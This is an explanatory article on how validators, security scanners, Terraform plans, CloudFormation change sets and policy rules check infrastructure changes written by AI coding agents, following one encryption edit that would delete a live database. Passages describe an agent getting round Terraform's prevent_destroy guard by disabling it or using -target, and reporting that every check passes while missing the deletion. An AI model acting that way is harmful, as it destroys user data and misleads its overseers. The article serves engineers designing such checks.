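# Plan previews, policy rules and validator feedback as checks on model-written infrastructure changes

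## What happens between a written configuration and a changed cloud?

Infrastructure as code is the practice of describing computer infrastructure in text files and having a tool build it from them. Much of that infrastructure is rented from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. Customers order servers, databases, networks and storage through the provider's application programming interface (API), a set of requests that one program can send to another. People can also place these orders by hand in a web console, but *Terraform* (Howard, 2022) describes that as tedious and error-prone, and as prohibitive once the resources multiply and spread across regions. With a file, colleagues can read a change before it happens, look up who made the last one, and build the same system again.

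Language models now write a good deal of this code. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) counted the pull requests (proposed changes that wait for review before they join a project) that touched infrastructure code in public GitHub repositories. Those with traces of a coding agent rose from under 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026, more than a fifth of that month's total of about 35,400 from people, bots and agents. The agent count is probably too low, since a developer who pastes a model's answer into a file leaves no trace of it. The stakes also differ from those of ordinary code. Barrak and colleagues point out that an infrastructure change can open a network path, grant a permission or start a costly resource once somebody applies it. So organisations put a series of checks between the file and the cloud, most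 of them automatic.

### Configuration, provider and state

Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, dominates both practice and research. About 83% of the pull requests that Barrak and colleagues collected changed Terraform files. Other tools, such as AWS's CloudFormation, do similar work, but the terms used here are Terraform's.

A configuration is the set of files that describes one system. In Terraform, people write it as a series of blocks in a language called HCL, and each resource block describes one thing, such as a server, a network or a database. The language is declarative, which means that the files describe the end state and Terraform works out the steps, as HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?* explains. If an engineer specifies three servers, Terraform might start three, start one more or shut two down, depending on what already exists.

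Terraform relies on plug-ins called providers to manage resources such as an AWS database. Each provider covers one cloud or service. It defines the available resource types and the arguments each type accepts, and it turns configuration blocks into API calls. There are thousands of providers, and a step called initialisation installs the ones a configuration needs. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* places this step after writing the configuration and before planning.

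Terraform's state records which real resources belong to the configuration. A block might label a database `orders`, but AWS uses its own identifier for that database. According to HashiCorp's *State*, the record exists mainly to link the two. In Howard's example, the files declare a virtual machine and the state shows that it already exists, so Terraform updates it or leaves it alone instead of creating a second one.

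A block of configuration looks the same whether it describes a database that nobody has built yet or one that has held customer records for years. A reader can tell which only by checking the state and the cloud behind it.

### Plan and apply

The plan is a preview of what Terraform would create, update, replace or delete, and making it changes nothing in the cloud. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the existing resources to update its record of them, compares the configuration with that record, and proposes the actions that would make the resources match the configuration.

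The apply step carries out the actions. Terraform sends the requests through the provider, in an order that respects the dependencies between resources, and writes the results into the state.

By default, the apply command makes a new plan and waits for a person to approve it. Automated pipelines more often save a plan to a file and pass that file to apply. HashiCorp calls a plan that isn't saved "speculative". If someone else changes the system after the preview, the effect of applying the configuration may differ from what the reviewers read. HashiCorp therefore tells users to check that the final plan still matches their intent.

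### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools: it reads files, runs commands and uses the output in its next step. When asked to change infrastructure, it does roughly what an engineer would. It reads the repository and any standing instructions, edits the relevant block, and runs whatever validators it can reach. A validator is any automatic check that accepts or rejects the work, with a message. If a check fails, the agent revises its edit before opening a pull request. Microsoft's *Platform Engineering for the Agentic AI era* (2026) outlines such a routine for GitHub's Copilot agent, including further revisions after a reviewer comments.

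An agent could in principle skip the configuration files and call the cloud's API directly. In a Microsoft post, two employees argue that for now agents work through infrastructure as code rather than replacing it, because the files provide a history, a preview that people can review, and a fixed description to compare with the live system. They predict that this will change and that the files will become one output format among several.

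Whether the agent may also run apply is a separate decision. HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform is the control plane for AI-driven infrastructure*, which also promotes HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service for running Terraform in teams, says: "The agent can propose. It should not decide." HashiCorp also offers the Terraform MCP server, which connects AI assistants to a team's Terraform data. Its *Terraform MCP server is now generally available* presents the server largely as a way to ask questions and make sense of plans. But according to a practitioner's post, *Terraform MCP server GA*, a single setting in the server determines whether an agent can run apply against a production system. The setting was off by default when the server became generally available on 11 June 2026, but any team can turn it on.

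### The checks in order

In a fully equipped pipeline a change meets the following checks, roughly in this sequence.

1. Format and schema validation reads the configuration files and the provider's schema (its list of resource types and their arguments), looking for broken syntax, misspelt names and values of the wrong type.
2. A linter and a security scanner read the same files against a catalogue of rules about bad practice and known weaknesses, and report each violation as a finding.
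3. The plan step reads the configuration, the state and the live resources.
4. Policy rules, which an organisation writes as small programs, read the plan, usually in the machine-readable format JSON.
5. A human approver reads the changed files, the plan, or both, along with whatever the earlier checks reported.
6. Apply reads the approved plan and sends the requests to the cloud, whose API can still refuse them.

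The early checks are easy to run because they examine so little. HashiCorp's *terraform validate command* describes a test that ignores the existing state and contacts no remote service, so a text editor can safely run it every time someone saves a file. Terraform repeats this test whenever it makes a plan. From the third check onwards, the pipeline needs access to the real system, and the results depend on that system's condition at the time.

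Organisations arrange these steps differently. HashiCorp's *Run states and stages* describes the sequence for HCP Terraform, which can call outside tools at several points. Tools called before the plan receive the configuration, so a scanner can run there. Tools called after the plan receive the plan as JSON. The team marks each tool as mandatory or advisory. The run stops if a mandatory tool fails, but continues with a warning if an advisory one does. HCP Terraform then applies policy rules, written either for Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used policy engine, or for HashiCorp's own engine, Sentinel. Then the run pauses until someone with the right permission confirms it.

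A team can skip that last pause by turning on auto-apply, which applies a plan triggered by a new commit once the policies pass. The last person to look at the change is then whoever merged the pull request, and they may have read the code without seeing the final plan.

Microsoft describes a similar set of layers on its own platform, where the scanner blocks bad code before the merge and policy rules apply at plan time. It adds a final check at deployment, when the cloud itself uses Azure Policy to deny or flag a forbidden resource, regardless of the earlier checks.

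Terraform alone supplies much less than this. Its command-line program validates the configuration, plans the changes, prompts for approval and applies them. Somebody has to add the scanner, the policy rules and the second reviewer, and an agent with a terminal and cloud credentials is subject only to the checks on the route it uses to make changes.

### One edit to a live database

Consider an online shop whose customer orders sit in a production database. The database runs on AWS's Relational Database Service (RDS), has been live for two years, and appears in the shop's Terraform configuration as a resource of type `aws_db_instance`. One morning the security scanner reports that its storage is unencrypted. An engineer passes the finding to a coding agent and tells it to fix the problem. The agent finds the block and adds one line, the last in this shortened version:

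```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  engine            = "postgres"
  instance_class    = "db.m7i.large"
  allocated_storage = 200
  storage_encrypted = true
}
```

The shop is invented, but the finding is standard. AWS publishes a scanner rule for it and rates the severity High. The rule comes with two code samples, one failing and one passing, which differ only in this line and their comments. The open-source scanner Trivy has an equivalent rule, also rated high, and Aqua Security's *Encrypt Instance Storage Data* gives the same line as the fix in Terraform. An agent that reads either rule's documentation will find the edit it was about to make.

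How such a rule works is no mystery. Fluid Attacks' *Terraform Storage Encrypted False* describes a scan that looks through the configuration for database blocks and reports any in which the encryption argument is false or missing. A missing argument counts because, as AWS's *storageEncrypted* states, a database instance has no encryption unless somebody asks for it. (Aurora, a separate AWS database product, is different: AWS's *Amazon Aurora now supports Server-Side Encryption by default* (2026) announced that new clusters get encryption automatically from 16 February 2026. The shop's database is an ordinary RDS instance.)

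The rule has a sound purpose, since someone who gets hold of an unencrypted database's storage can read what is on it. AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources* says that encryption covers the storage, logs, automated backups, snapshots and read replicas (copies that serve queries). It has little effect on performance, and the applications that use the database need no changes. The edit looks about as safe as any an agent could make. Later sections follow it through the checks.

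### Valid, permitted, wanted

Three questions about any proposed change run together easily in conversation, and they need separate answers.

A configuration is valid if Terraform and the provider accept it as a well-formed description of something the cloud can build. These rules come from the language and the provider's schema, and are the same for every organisation.

Scanners and policy as code both check whether a change is permitted by comparing it with written rules, but the rules come from different sources. A scanner's rules usually reflect its vendor's general judgement of what is dangerous. Policy as code expresses the organisation's own rules as programs, specifying what it allows in a particular account. A machine can apply either kind of rule, provided that someone thought of it beforehand.

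The change can also be checked against intent, meaning what the person asking for it wants, including what they left unsaid. Nobody has written that down in full. HashiCorp advises comparing the final plan with one's intent, which leaves the comparison to the person reading the plan.

The answers often differ. A misspelt argument makes a configuration invalid even if the intended change is right. A publicly readable storage bucket is valid, and may be what the engineer wanted for a public website, but a company rule can forbid it. A request for ten servers can be valid and comply with every rule when the engineer meant to ask for one.

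The change to the shop's database is valid if `aws_db_instance` has an argument named `storage_encrypted` that accepts the value `true`. It is permitted if it satisfies the scanner's rule and any rules the shop has set for changes to production. The engineer asked only for encryption, but she presumably also wants to keep the orders already in the database and to keep the shop open during the change.

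## What do schema validators, linters and security scanners examine?

The first tools to check the shop's new line only read text. None of them opens the database, and most need no cloud account. A schema validator checks the line only against the provider's schema. A linter also checks particular values against known facts, such as which server sizes AWS sells, and a security scanner looks for settings that its makers consider dangerous.

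### Schema validation

`terraform validate` parses the files as HCL, checks each block against the provider's schema, and checks that references point to declared objects. It reports an error if, for example, a server is attached to a network that no file declares. Before it runs, initialisation must install any modules (reusable packages of configuration that other files call).

Different models tend to fail different checks. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven models on AWS configurations in May 2026 and classified the error messages. The two smallest, CodeLlama 13B and Magicoder 7B, produced many files that Terraform couldn't parse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, WizardCoder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B tended to use syntax that the AWS provider no longer supported. Some of those files would probably have been valid a few years earlier, because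 the schema changes with the provider's version. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 mostly referred to resources they had never declared. GPT-5.4 also wrote circular designs in which an encryption key and a log store each had to exist before the other. Vargas and colleagues attribute these two models' errors to attempting more secure designs and leaving out some of the pieces.

The error messages are fairly useful for repairs. HashiCorp documents a JSON format in which each message has a short summary and, usually, the position in the file and the offending code. Only errors make a configuration invalid, so an agent that checks only whether the configuration is valid will miss warnings, which are advisory.

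Validation checks a configuration regardless of the variable values supplied for a particular run. In the same experiment, 413 configurations passed validation and then failed at the plan step, 346 of them because a required variable had no value. That number makes the models look worse than they were, because engineers often declare a variable without a default and supply the value later, and the test harness supplied none.

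Kubernetes, a system for running programs in containers across many machines, has a similar check. Each of its configuration files, called manifests, names a kind of object and an API version, which together determine the schema of permitted fields. A tool such as kubeconform can compare a manifest with that schema offline, and the cluster's API server validates the manifest again when somebody submits it. Teams that define their own kinds of object have to supply schemas for them. As in Terraform, a valid configuration can still be unsafe, since a manifest that runs a program with full administrator rights can match its schema. Security scanners catch some of these problems. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) used 20 flawed manifests from the test suite of Checkov, an open-source scanner, whose faults included excessive permissions and missing runtime protections.

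### Linters and the values a cloud accepts

A server of type `t1.2xlarge` passes schema validation even though AWS has no such type, because the schema requires only that the value be text. According to TFLint, a linter for Terraform, neither the validate command nor the plan catches the mistake, and the error appears at apply. TFLint's AWS rule set, which had more than 700 rules in April 2025, exists largely to find such errors earlier.

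The equivalent for CloudFormation is cfn-lint, which AWS says checks templates against CloudFormation's resource schemas and also checks values and good practice. For version 1, AWS refined those schemas with data from its pricing API and from the library its Python toolkit is built on. The pricing data is presumably useful because it lists what AWS sells.

Linters report nothing when they can't work out a value. cfn-lint's developers promise not to fail a template merely because the tool couldn't interpret an expression. TFLint ignores variables that have no default or are marked as sensitive, and anything that depends on the state. If it can't determine how many copies of a resource the configuration creates, it skips the resource altogether. These choices are reasonable, since people would soon turn off a linter that flagged every unknown. But a clean result covers only the values the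 linter could resolve, and it doesn't list the ones the linter skipped.

A linter that reads only the template can't detect problems that depend on the account, such as a used-up service quota. CloudFormation runs a further validation when it prepares a change, and the permissions AWS lists for this validation include reading the account's service quotas and the contents of storage buckets.

### One scanner rule, taken apart

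The kind of encryption missing from the shop's database is often missing from human-written code. Verdet (2025) ran Checkov and an older scanner, Tfsec, on 812 open-source Terraform projects and found that developers neglected encryption at rest more than any other category. Checkov's rule for RDS databases is short, and Checkov's *Create Custom Policy* uses it as the worked example for writing custom rules.

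The rule's identifier, `CKV_AWS_16`, consists of a prefix for Checkov, the cloud provider and a serial number. The rule also has a name that states the desired result, a category (encryption) and a list of the resource types it applies to, here only `aws_db_instance`. The rest is a small Python function. Checkov converts each matching block into a table of arguments and values and passes it to the function. The resource passes if `storage_encrypted` is present and its value counts as true, and fails otherwise.

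Checkov evaluates every matching resource separately, so a file with three databases gets three results. Checkov's *Contribution Overview* lists two results besides pass and fail: "unknown", for cases that the rule's logic doesn't cover, and "skipped", for when somebody has added a comment telling Checkov to ignore the rule there. For the shop's database, before the edit, the finding would look roughly like this:

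```
Check: CKV_AWS_16: "Ensure all data stored in the RDS is securely encrypted at rest"
    FAILED for resource: aws_db_instance.orders
    File: /main.tf:1-5
```

Other rules check the links between resources. For these, Checkov builds a graph of the configuration, with resources as points and references as connections. Checkov's *Contributing YAML-based Custom Policies* shows one such rule, `CKV2_AWS_9`, which requires every disk volume to belong to a backup plan. A rule that checks only the disk's own block can't test this, because a separate resource selects what to back up. Graph rules can catch such omissions, but the scan must include both resources. If another team keeps the backup plan in its own repository, a scan of the disk's repository will probably report the disk as unprotected when it isn't.

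### The argument and the property

According to its name, `CKV_AWS_16` checks that all data in the database is securely encrypted, but its function checks only that one block of text contains one argument with a suitable value. The rule is useful because the data usually is encrypted when the check passes, though exceptions are easy to find.

The Checkov rule `CKV_AWS_16` checks only whether a database's storage is encrypted. The sample database in Checkov's documentation has the username `postgres` and the password `postgres` written in the file. Adding the encryption argument makes it pass the rule, although anyone who can reach the database and guess that password can read everything in it. Another rule may well catch the password.

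The file can also differ from what is running in the cloud. AWS Config, a service that evaluates live resources, has a counterpart rule that checks whether the database instance itself is encrypted, according to AWS's *rds-storage-encrypted*. Between the agent's edit and the apply step, Checkov would pass the shop's file while AWS Config would still report the shop's database as unencrypted. A database created by hand in the console would never appear in Checkov's results.

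Connection rules have the same weakness. An example in the YAML edition of Checkov's *Create Custom Policy* requires every load balancer, a device that spreads traffic over several servers, to have a security group, which is AWS's term for a set of firewall rules. A security group that allows traffic from the whole internet satisfies the requirement. The guide also warns that a condition on a list passes if any item meets it. A rule that uses "does not contain" to ban a dangerous address range will therefore pass a firewall that lists that range beside a harmless one. To ban the range, the rule has to negate the whole "contains" condition instead.

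Narrow rules have the advantage that a plausible but irrelevant edit can't satisfy them. Chauhan gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a server template with unencrypted disks and asked for a fix. The model turned off the server's public IP address and left the disks as they were. A hurried reviewer might have accepted this as a security improvement, but the template still failed Checkov's disk encryption rule because the required argument was missing.

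### Hidden values and missing context

Real configurations usually define some values outside the blocks that use them. An engineer might write `storage_encrypted = var.encrypt` and set the variable in another file, or create the whole database with a module that another team maintains.

Checkov replaces variables with their default values. In the example in Checkov's *Handling Variables*, a storage bucket takes its access setting from a variable. The bucket fails when the variable's default is public and passes when it is private. But Terraform uses a default only when nobody supplies another value, so if the production settings override it, a scan that uses the default checks a configuration that nobody will deploy. The published code of `CKV_AWS_16` would also pass a variable that Checkov couldn't resolve if the variable stayed in the table as text, because Python counts any non-empty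 text as true.

Trivy evaluates variables too, accepts files of production values, and downloads remote modules to scan them. Its documentation warns that a configuration from an untrusted author can therefore make even a read-only scan contact addresses the author chose. Trivy doesn't call the cloud provider, so it can't resolve blocks that look up existing cloud resources, or values that don't exist until the provider creates a resource, such as an automatically assigned address. It treats these values as unknown or uses a default, which the documentation says can cause both false alarms and missed problems.

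TFLint's *Calling Modules* explains that, by default, the linter follows only modules stored alongside the configuration. In any module it follows, it reports only problems that trace back to a value the caller passed in. To find other problems, a team has to lint the module's own directory.

Both scanners can read a plan instead of the source files. Checkov's *Terraform Plan Scanning* recommends this for the extra context, since Terraform has by then filled in many of the values. But the plan loses some of the links between resources that connection rules depend on, particularly where one block generates several copies. Checkov can combine the plan with the source files, though this makes the scan slower.

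A scanner can read a setting correctly and still give the wrong advice, because resolving the configuration doesn't supply context that nobody wrote down. One of Checkov's sample rules forbids public access to buckets tagged as holding payment-card data. If someone forgets the tag, a public bucket of card data passes. A general rule against public buckets makes the opposite error when it flags a bucket that serves a public website.

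### When two scanners disagree

Vargas and colleagues ran Checkov and Trivy on the same model-written files, so their study helps show how much a pass depends on the choice of scanner. The tasks covered storage, encryption keys and networks on AWS. For the most detailed prompts, which named specific rules from both tools, they compared results on 646 valid configurations. Of these, 36 passed both scanners, 405 failed both, and 205, nearly a third, passed Trivy but failed Checkov. No configuration passed Checkov but failed Trivy.

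The paper concludes that Checkov is strictly harder to pass than Trivy. That was true for these files and settings, but some of the gap must come from how the paper defined a pass. A file passed Checkov only if it failed no rules, whereas it could pass Trivy with any number of low-severity findings. The claim that a Checkov pass implies a Trivy pass rests on 36 files, 31 of which came from one model, Claude Opus 4.

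The catalogues also differ in what they count as a fault. Two of the most common Checkov failures in the study were storage buckets without event notifications (583 failures) and buckets without a copy in another region (534). A second copy costs money, and many buckets don't need one. Vargas and colleagues suggest a configuration that passes only Trivy may be acceptable outside production. *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Ryo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that model-written scripts typically had around five to fifteen Checkov violations each. An agent that receives such a list has to work out which violations matter, or it will treat a missing replica as seriously as a database open to the internet.

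One result suggests that a scanner can penalise a more careful design. When the prompts gave detailed requirements instead of general security advice, the number of GPT-5.4's configurations that passed Trivy fell from 51 to 24. Vargas and colleagues attribute this to the model adding encrypted log stores whose references Trivy couldn't resolve. If they are right, some of those failures reflect the limits of Trivy's analysis more than the security of the configuration.

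They recommend running several scanners, which seems sensible because one tool reports much that the other doesn't. The two tools will still miss some of the same problems, because both read files rather than observe a running system.

### The database edit at this stage

The agent has now added `storage_encrypted = true` to the shop's database. `terraform validate` accepts the line because the argument exists and takes a true-or-false value. TFLint reports nothing new because the edit doesn't touch the instance type or any other value restricted to a list. Checkov checks that the argument is set to true and changes the result for `aws_db_instance.orders` from failed to passed. Trivy's finding disappears as well. The agent can accurately report that it has fixed the finding and that every check passes.

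None of these results covers the orders stored in the database, and all of them would have been the same if the database didn't exist yet. Checkov's documentation describes `CKV_AWS_16` as a rule for "new RDS services", but the function cannot distinguish a new database from an old one.

The only hint is in the documentation for Trivy's version of the rule. Besides the one-line Terraform fix, Aqua Security lists eleven steps there for encrypting an existing database in the AWS console. The operator takes a snapshot of the database, makes an encrypted copy of the snapshot, restores the copy as a new database, updates the address that applications connect to, and deletes the old database.

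## What does a plan preview show, and what can it not know?

The plan is the first check run against the shop's actual database, and the first to show a problem. To encrypt the storage, Terraform would delete the database and replace it with an empty one.

### How Terraform computes a plan

Terraform first updates its state by using the provider to read the current settings of the resources listed there. This refresh lets the plan include changes that somebody made by hand in the console. Users can turn it off with `-refresh=false` to save time, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect.

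Terraform then evaluates the configuration. It fills in the variables, expands the modules, works out how many copies of each resource the files define, and follows references between blocks. This produces the desired settings for every resource, with gaps where a value doesn't exist yet.

The provider receives the recorded and desired settings, computes the difference, and marks any argument that can't be changed on an existing resource. It does this mostly from its own code, without submitting the change to AWS for a trial run, so the plan's accuracy is limited by how well the provider models AWS's behavior.

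Last, Terraform orders the actions by dependency. It creates a network before the servers inside it, and deletes them in reverse order. Actions that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, up to ten by default.

There are four main actions. Terraform creates a resource when a block has no counterpart in the state, and deletes a resource when its block is gone but the state still lists it. An update changes an existing resource in place. A replacement deletes the resource and creates a new one under the same label, usually because the edit changed an argument that the provider can't update in place. A user can also request a replacement, for instance when a server is faulty. Terraform normally deletes the old resource first, but the `create_before_destroy` setting reverses the order.

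### The plan for the orders database

RDS can encrypt a database only at creation. AWS lists this among the service's limitations, and its CloudFormation reference marks the encryption setting "Update requires: Replacement". Terraform's AWS provider also treats the change as a replacement. In *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user describes adding `storage_encrypted = true` to an existing PostgreSQL database and finding that the plan would destroy it. A reply pointed to the provider's source code, where the argument is marked `ForceNew`, meaning that changing it requires a new resource.

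A saved plan is a binary file, and `terraform show -json` converts it into JSON for other programs. In the format that HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* documents, the shop's plan would contain an entry like this one, here much shortened:

```json
{
  "resource_changes": [
    {
      "address": "aws_db_instance.orders",
      "change": {
        "actions": ["delete", "create"],
        "before": {
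          "allocated_storage": 200,
          "storage_encrypted": false
        },
        "after": {
          "allocated_storage": 200,
          "storage_encrypted": true
        },
        "after_unknown": {
          "id": true,
          "endpoint": true
        },
        "replace_paths": [["storage_encrypted"]]
      },
      "action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update"
    }
  ]
}
```

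The `resource_changes` list has an entry for each resource. The `before` and `after` fields hold its old and new settings. `after_unknown` marks values that won't exist until apply, such as the new database's identifier and the address that applications connect to. `replace_paths` gives the argument that caused the replacement. The format represents a replacement as a deletion plus a creation so that a program can search for "delete" and find every resource that will be deleted.

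The human-readable version contains the same information. It labels the encryption line "forces replacement" and ends with a count: one to add, none to change, one to destroy.

`terraform plan` shows the warning but still succeeds. By default, it returns the same success code whether it proposes no changes or the deletion of every resource. The `-detailed-exitcode` option adds a separate code for plans that contain changes, but that code is the same for a new label on a server as for a deleted database. An agent that checks only whether the command succeeded will miss the replacement.

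An agent can read the output instead. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server* describes an assistant that runs speculative plans and explains the results to a newly hired engineer. The piece is promotional and gives no figures on how often such explanations are right. Giving an agent the whole saved plan file also exposes passwords and other sensitive values, which the file stores in clear text even when Terraform hides them on the screen.

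### What replacement does to the data

The new database would have the right engine, size and encrypted storage, but it would contain no orders, because Terraform recreates only what the configuration describes, and that doesn't include the rows. AWS's CloudFormation reference warns that with the same operation in CloudFormation, "you lose the data" unless somebody takes a snapshot before the update.

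The existing backups may not help much. By default, the Terraform provider has AWS remove a database's automated backups as soon as the database is deleted, according to OpenFabr's copy of the provider documentation. Manual snapshots survive. The provider also takes a final snapshot before deleting, unless the configuration sets `skip_final_snapshot` to true. The forum user's configuration set it to true, as does the sample code in HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage AWS RDS instances*, where skipping the snapshot is convenient because the data has no value.

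RDS can't restore an unencrypted snapshot to an encrypted database, so even with a final snapshot, the shop would have an outage while somebody made an encrypted copy and restored the data from it.

The safe approach is to copy the database before deleting anything, as in Aqua Security's eleven steps. For encrypting an existing database, AWS also offers and recommends blue/green deployments. These keep a second database in sync with the live one until the operator switches the applications over. With either method, someone must then link Terraform's state to the new database, or the next plan will still include replacing the old one.

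In AWS's procedure for CloudFormation, the operator stops the applications, takes a snapshot, puts the snapshot's identifier in the template, and runs the update. A template that restores from a snapshot shouldn't set `StorageEncrypted`, because the database inherits that value from the snapshot. If the operator restores from an encrypted copy, the data ends up encrypted and intact, but the template lacks the line that a rule like `CKV_AWS_16` looks for. A scanner that reads only the template would presumably fail this safe version and pass the destructive one.

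### When the plan succeeds and the apply fails

RDS has a deletion protection setting, which is off by default. Ansible's *amazon.aws.rds_instance module* states that a database can't be deleted while the setting is on. If the shop had turned it on, the plan would still succeed and propose the replacement, because the provider doesn't test the deletion while planning. At apply, Terraform would send the delete request, RDS would reject it, and the run would stop with the orders intact.

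That outcome depends on Terraform deleting the old database first. If the block sets `create_before_destroy`, Terraform creates the empty database, points the application servers to it, and only then tries to delete the old one. RDS rejects the deletion, so the orders survive, but the shop is now running on a database without them.

Terraform's own guard, `prevent_destroy`, acts earlier. The forum user had set it, so the plan stopped with an error. The error message listed two ways to continue: disable the guard, or use the `-target` option to leave the database out of the plan. These suggestions are sensible for an engineer who knows what is in the database, but an agent whose task is to get the plan through receives them too.

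### Values that don't exist yet

If a firewall rule admits traffic from a server that Terraform hasn't created yet, the plan can show that the rule will exist but not which address it will admit.

The JSON plan's `planned_values` section conveniently shows the expected result, but it omits unknown values or sets them to null. HashiCorp warns that this makes them indistinguishable from values that were never set. A program that needs to tell them apart has to consult `after_unknown`. Otherwise, it may report a missing encryption key when the configuration specifies one that AWS hasn't created yet.

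Unknown values can also spread through a plan. The replacement database's new address isn't known until apply, so every resource that refers to it also has an unknown value in the plan. If one of those resources uses the address in an argument that can't be changed in place, Terraform has to plan to replace that resource too. Terraform may also postpone looking up existing resources until apply if the lookup depends on something still pending. It marks a plan as incomplete if it expects to need at least one more plan and apply afterwards.

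### State that doesn't match the cloud

The refresh covers only resources that the state already lists. If an engineer runs Terraform from a new laptop without the state file, the plan shows the whole system being created from scratch. It omits the existing system, but looks harmless because it contains no deletions. A state file from another system, or from an older version of the same one, is more dangerous because Terraform can then delete resources that nobody meant to include. Wrong state contributed to the loss of a production database at DataTalks.Club, an online course platform.

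Even with a correct state, a plan can include unexpected changes unrelated to the latest edit. In the forum thread *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, a user made a minor change elsewhere and got a plan to replace a database. The configuration asked for encryption, but the database came from an unencrypted snapshot, and the user found that the plan changed `storage_encrypted` from false to true. If someone at the shop merges the agent's line without applying it, the replacement will likewise appear in the next plan, perhaps for a colleague who only wanted to resize a server.

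Narrowing a plan with `-target` only hides such surprises. HashiCorp reserves the option for exceptional circumstances because routine use can leave differences between the configuration and the cloud undetected.

The cloud can also change between the preview and the apply. Applying the saved plan that reviewers read, instead of computing a new one, keeps the list of actions the same. Terraform also rejects a saved plan if the Terraform state has changed since the plan was made. But a change made in the cloud console doesn't update that state, so Terraform can apply a saved plan to a system that has changed since the review.

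### Refusals and interruptions at apply

A plan can succeed with credentials that would fail at the first real action, because planning mostly requires permission to read, while applying requires permission to create, change and delete. An apply can also fail after a successful plan because the account already has as many servers as AWS allows, or because another customer already owns the name chosen for a storage bucket. Terraform doesn't undo completed actions when a later one fails, so a failure partway through leaves the system in a state that the plan didn't show.

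Successful changes can disturb a service too. AWS's CloudFormation reference states whether changing each database setting causes an interruption. Adding storage causes none, but changing the instance class, which determines computing power, causes some. Terraform's plan shows both changes as updates, so a reader has to know from elsewhere that changing the instance class may briefly take the database offline.

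Timing adds to the uncertainty. RDS can delay some changes until a weekly maintenance window. Pulumi, which makes another infrastructure-as-code tool, notes that a later preview may then still show a difference even though the deployment succeeded. An agent might mistake this difference for a failed edit and attempt an unnecessary fix.

### CloudFormation's change sets and validation

CloudFormation's equivalent of a plan is the change set. AWS's *CreateChangeSet* explains that CloudFormation compares the information it holds about a stack (a group of resources it manages together) with the new submission. Because this comparison leaves out the live settings, an ordinary change set can miss a change that somebody made directly in the cloud. In 2025, AWS added drift-aware change sets, which include the live settings in the comparison.

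Change sets show deletions and replacements, but according to AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets*, they don't guarantee that the update will succeed. A user of Convox, a deployment platform built on AWS, described such a failure in *Can't push updates due to Cloudformation RDS template change*. The user was releasing a small application update unrelated to the database. The platform's new template set `StorageEncrypted` to false, where the old one had left it unset. This made CloudFormation require a replacement, even though the database was unencrypted before and would have stayed unencrypted. The update then failed because CloudFormation can't replace a resource that has a custom name. The failure blocked the release but probably also prevented data loss.

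AWS has recently added checks to catch more failures in advance. In November 2025, AWS (2025) announced that creating a change set would also test for three common problems: invalid syntax, names already in use in the account, and non-empty storage buckets that the change would delete. In July 2026, it extended validation to every stack created or updated directly, according to InfoQ's *AWS Introduces CloudFormation Express Mode for Faster Infrastructure Deployments* (2026).

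AWS's *Validate stack deployments* now describes six checks. Two of them, for syntax errors and name conflicts, stop the operation if they find a problem. The other four cover non-empty buckets, service quotas, container image repositories that aren't ready for deletion, and conflicts between AWS Config recorders. These four only produce warnings, and they run only when someone creates a change set, so a team that updates its stacks directly doesn't get them.

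Validation doesn't cover every resource type or every cause of failure. It doesn't support well over a hundred resource types, including DNS records and several kinds of database and cache. The bucket check looks for objects but not for access policies that could also prevent deletion. In a test of the early version, Classmethod's *CloudFormation Now Supports Early Validation That Detects Issues Such as Resource Conflicts* found that a change with conflicting user names in AWS's access management service passed validation and then failed during deployment. Users can also turn validation off for a single direct operation, which AWS suggests when a known false alarm blocks it.

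None of this would help the shop if it used CloudFormation. The six checks look for reasons a deployment might fail, and replacing the orders database could well succeed. The syntax is correct, the account has room for one more database, and a generated name won't clash. AWS warns about deleting a bucket that still holds objects because the deletion would fail. It has no such check for a database that holds orders, which RDS will delete on request unless deletion protection is on.

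When CloudFormation deploys a change after the preview, it normally waits until resources are stable before it reports completion. In express mode, also new in 2026, it reports completion as soon as the API accepts the request, when a resource may still be starting up or shutting down. AWS promotes the mode partly for AI-assisted development, where fast feedback is useful. Michał Piszczek, a chief technology officer quoted by InfoQ, points out that express mode also disables rollback by default. He considers that fine for agents creating throwaway systems but risky for anything a person may have to debug at night.

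### Previews in Azure and Kubernetes

Azure's what-if operation runs inside Azure Resource Manager, the service that handles deployments. It compares a submitted template with the live resources and returns the predicted changes, so it picks up changes made by hand in the portal without a separate state file. But what-if can't evaluate every expression in a template, particularly those that need values from a running resource. It also tends to report changes that won't happen, for example when Azure has filled in a default that the template doesn't mention. Whether it predicts deletions depends on the deployment mode. In the usual incremental mode it doesn't, because Azure leaves alone any resource that is missing from the template.

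A Kubernetes server-side dry run is closer to a real trial than a Terraform plan is. The cluster's API server receives the actual request, checks the sender's permissions, fills in defaults, validates the object, and runs the cluster's admission rules, which can modify or reject it. The server then returns the result without saving it. The dry run therefore fails if the sender lacks permission to make the change, while a Terraform plan can still succeed.

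A dry run stops before the programs that act on saved objects do anything. Kubernetes doesn't look for a machine with enough free memory, download the container image or start the program, so a manifest that names an unpublished image can pass. The dry run also handles each object separately, so it may reject a valid set of files because one of them belongs in a namespace (a named division of the cluster) that another file would have created first.

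## How do policy rules decide whether a plan may be applied?

The plan for the shop's database includes a deletion, but `terraform plan` still reports success. With policy as code, a policy engine checks the plan against the organisation's rules and returns a list of violations. If it finds any, the pipeline can stop before applying the plan.

### A rule against deleting databases

OPA accepts any JSON document as input and evaluates rules in its own language, Rego, so it needs no built-in knowledge of Terraform. According to HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform*, HCP Terraform gives OPA a document in which `input.plan` contains the plan and `input.run` describes the run, including who started it and with which options. The team also writes a query naming the rule to check, and the plan passes if the result is empty.

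This rule rejects any plan that would delete an RDS database:

```rego
package terraform.databases

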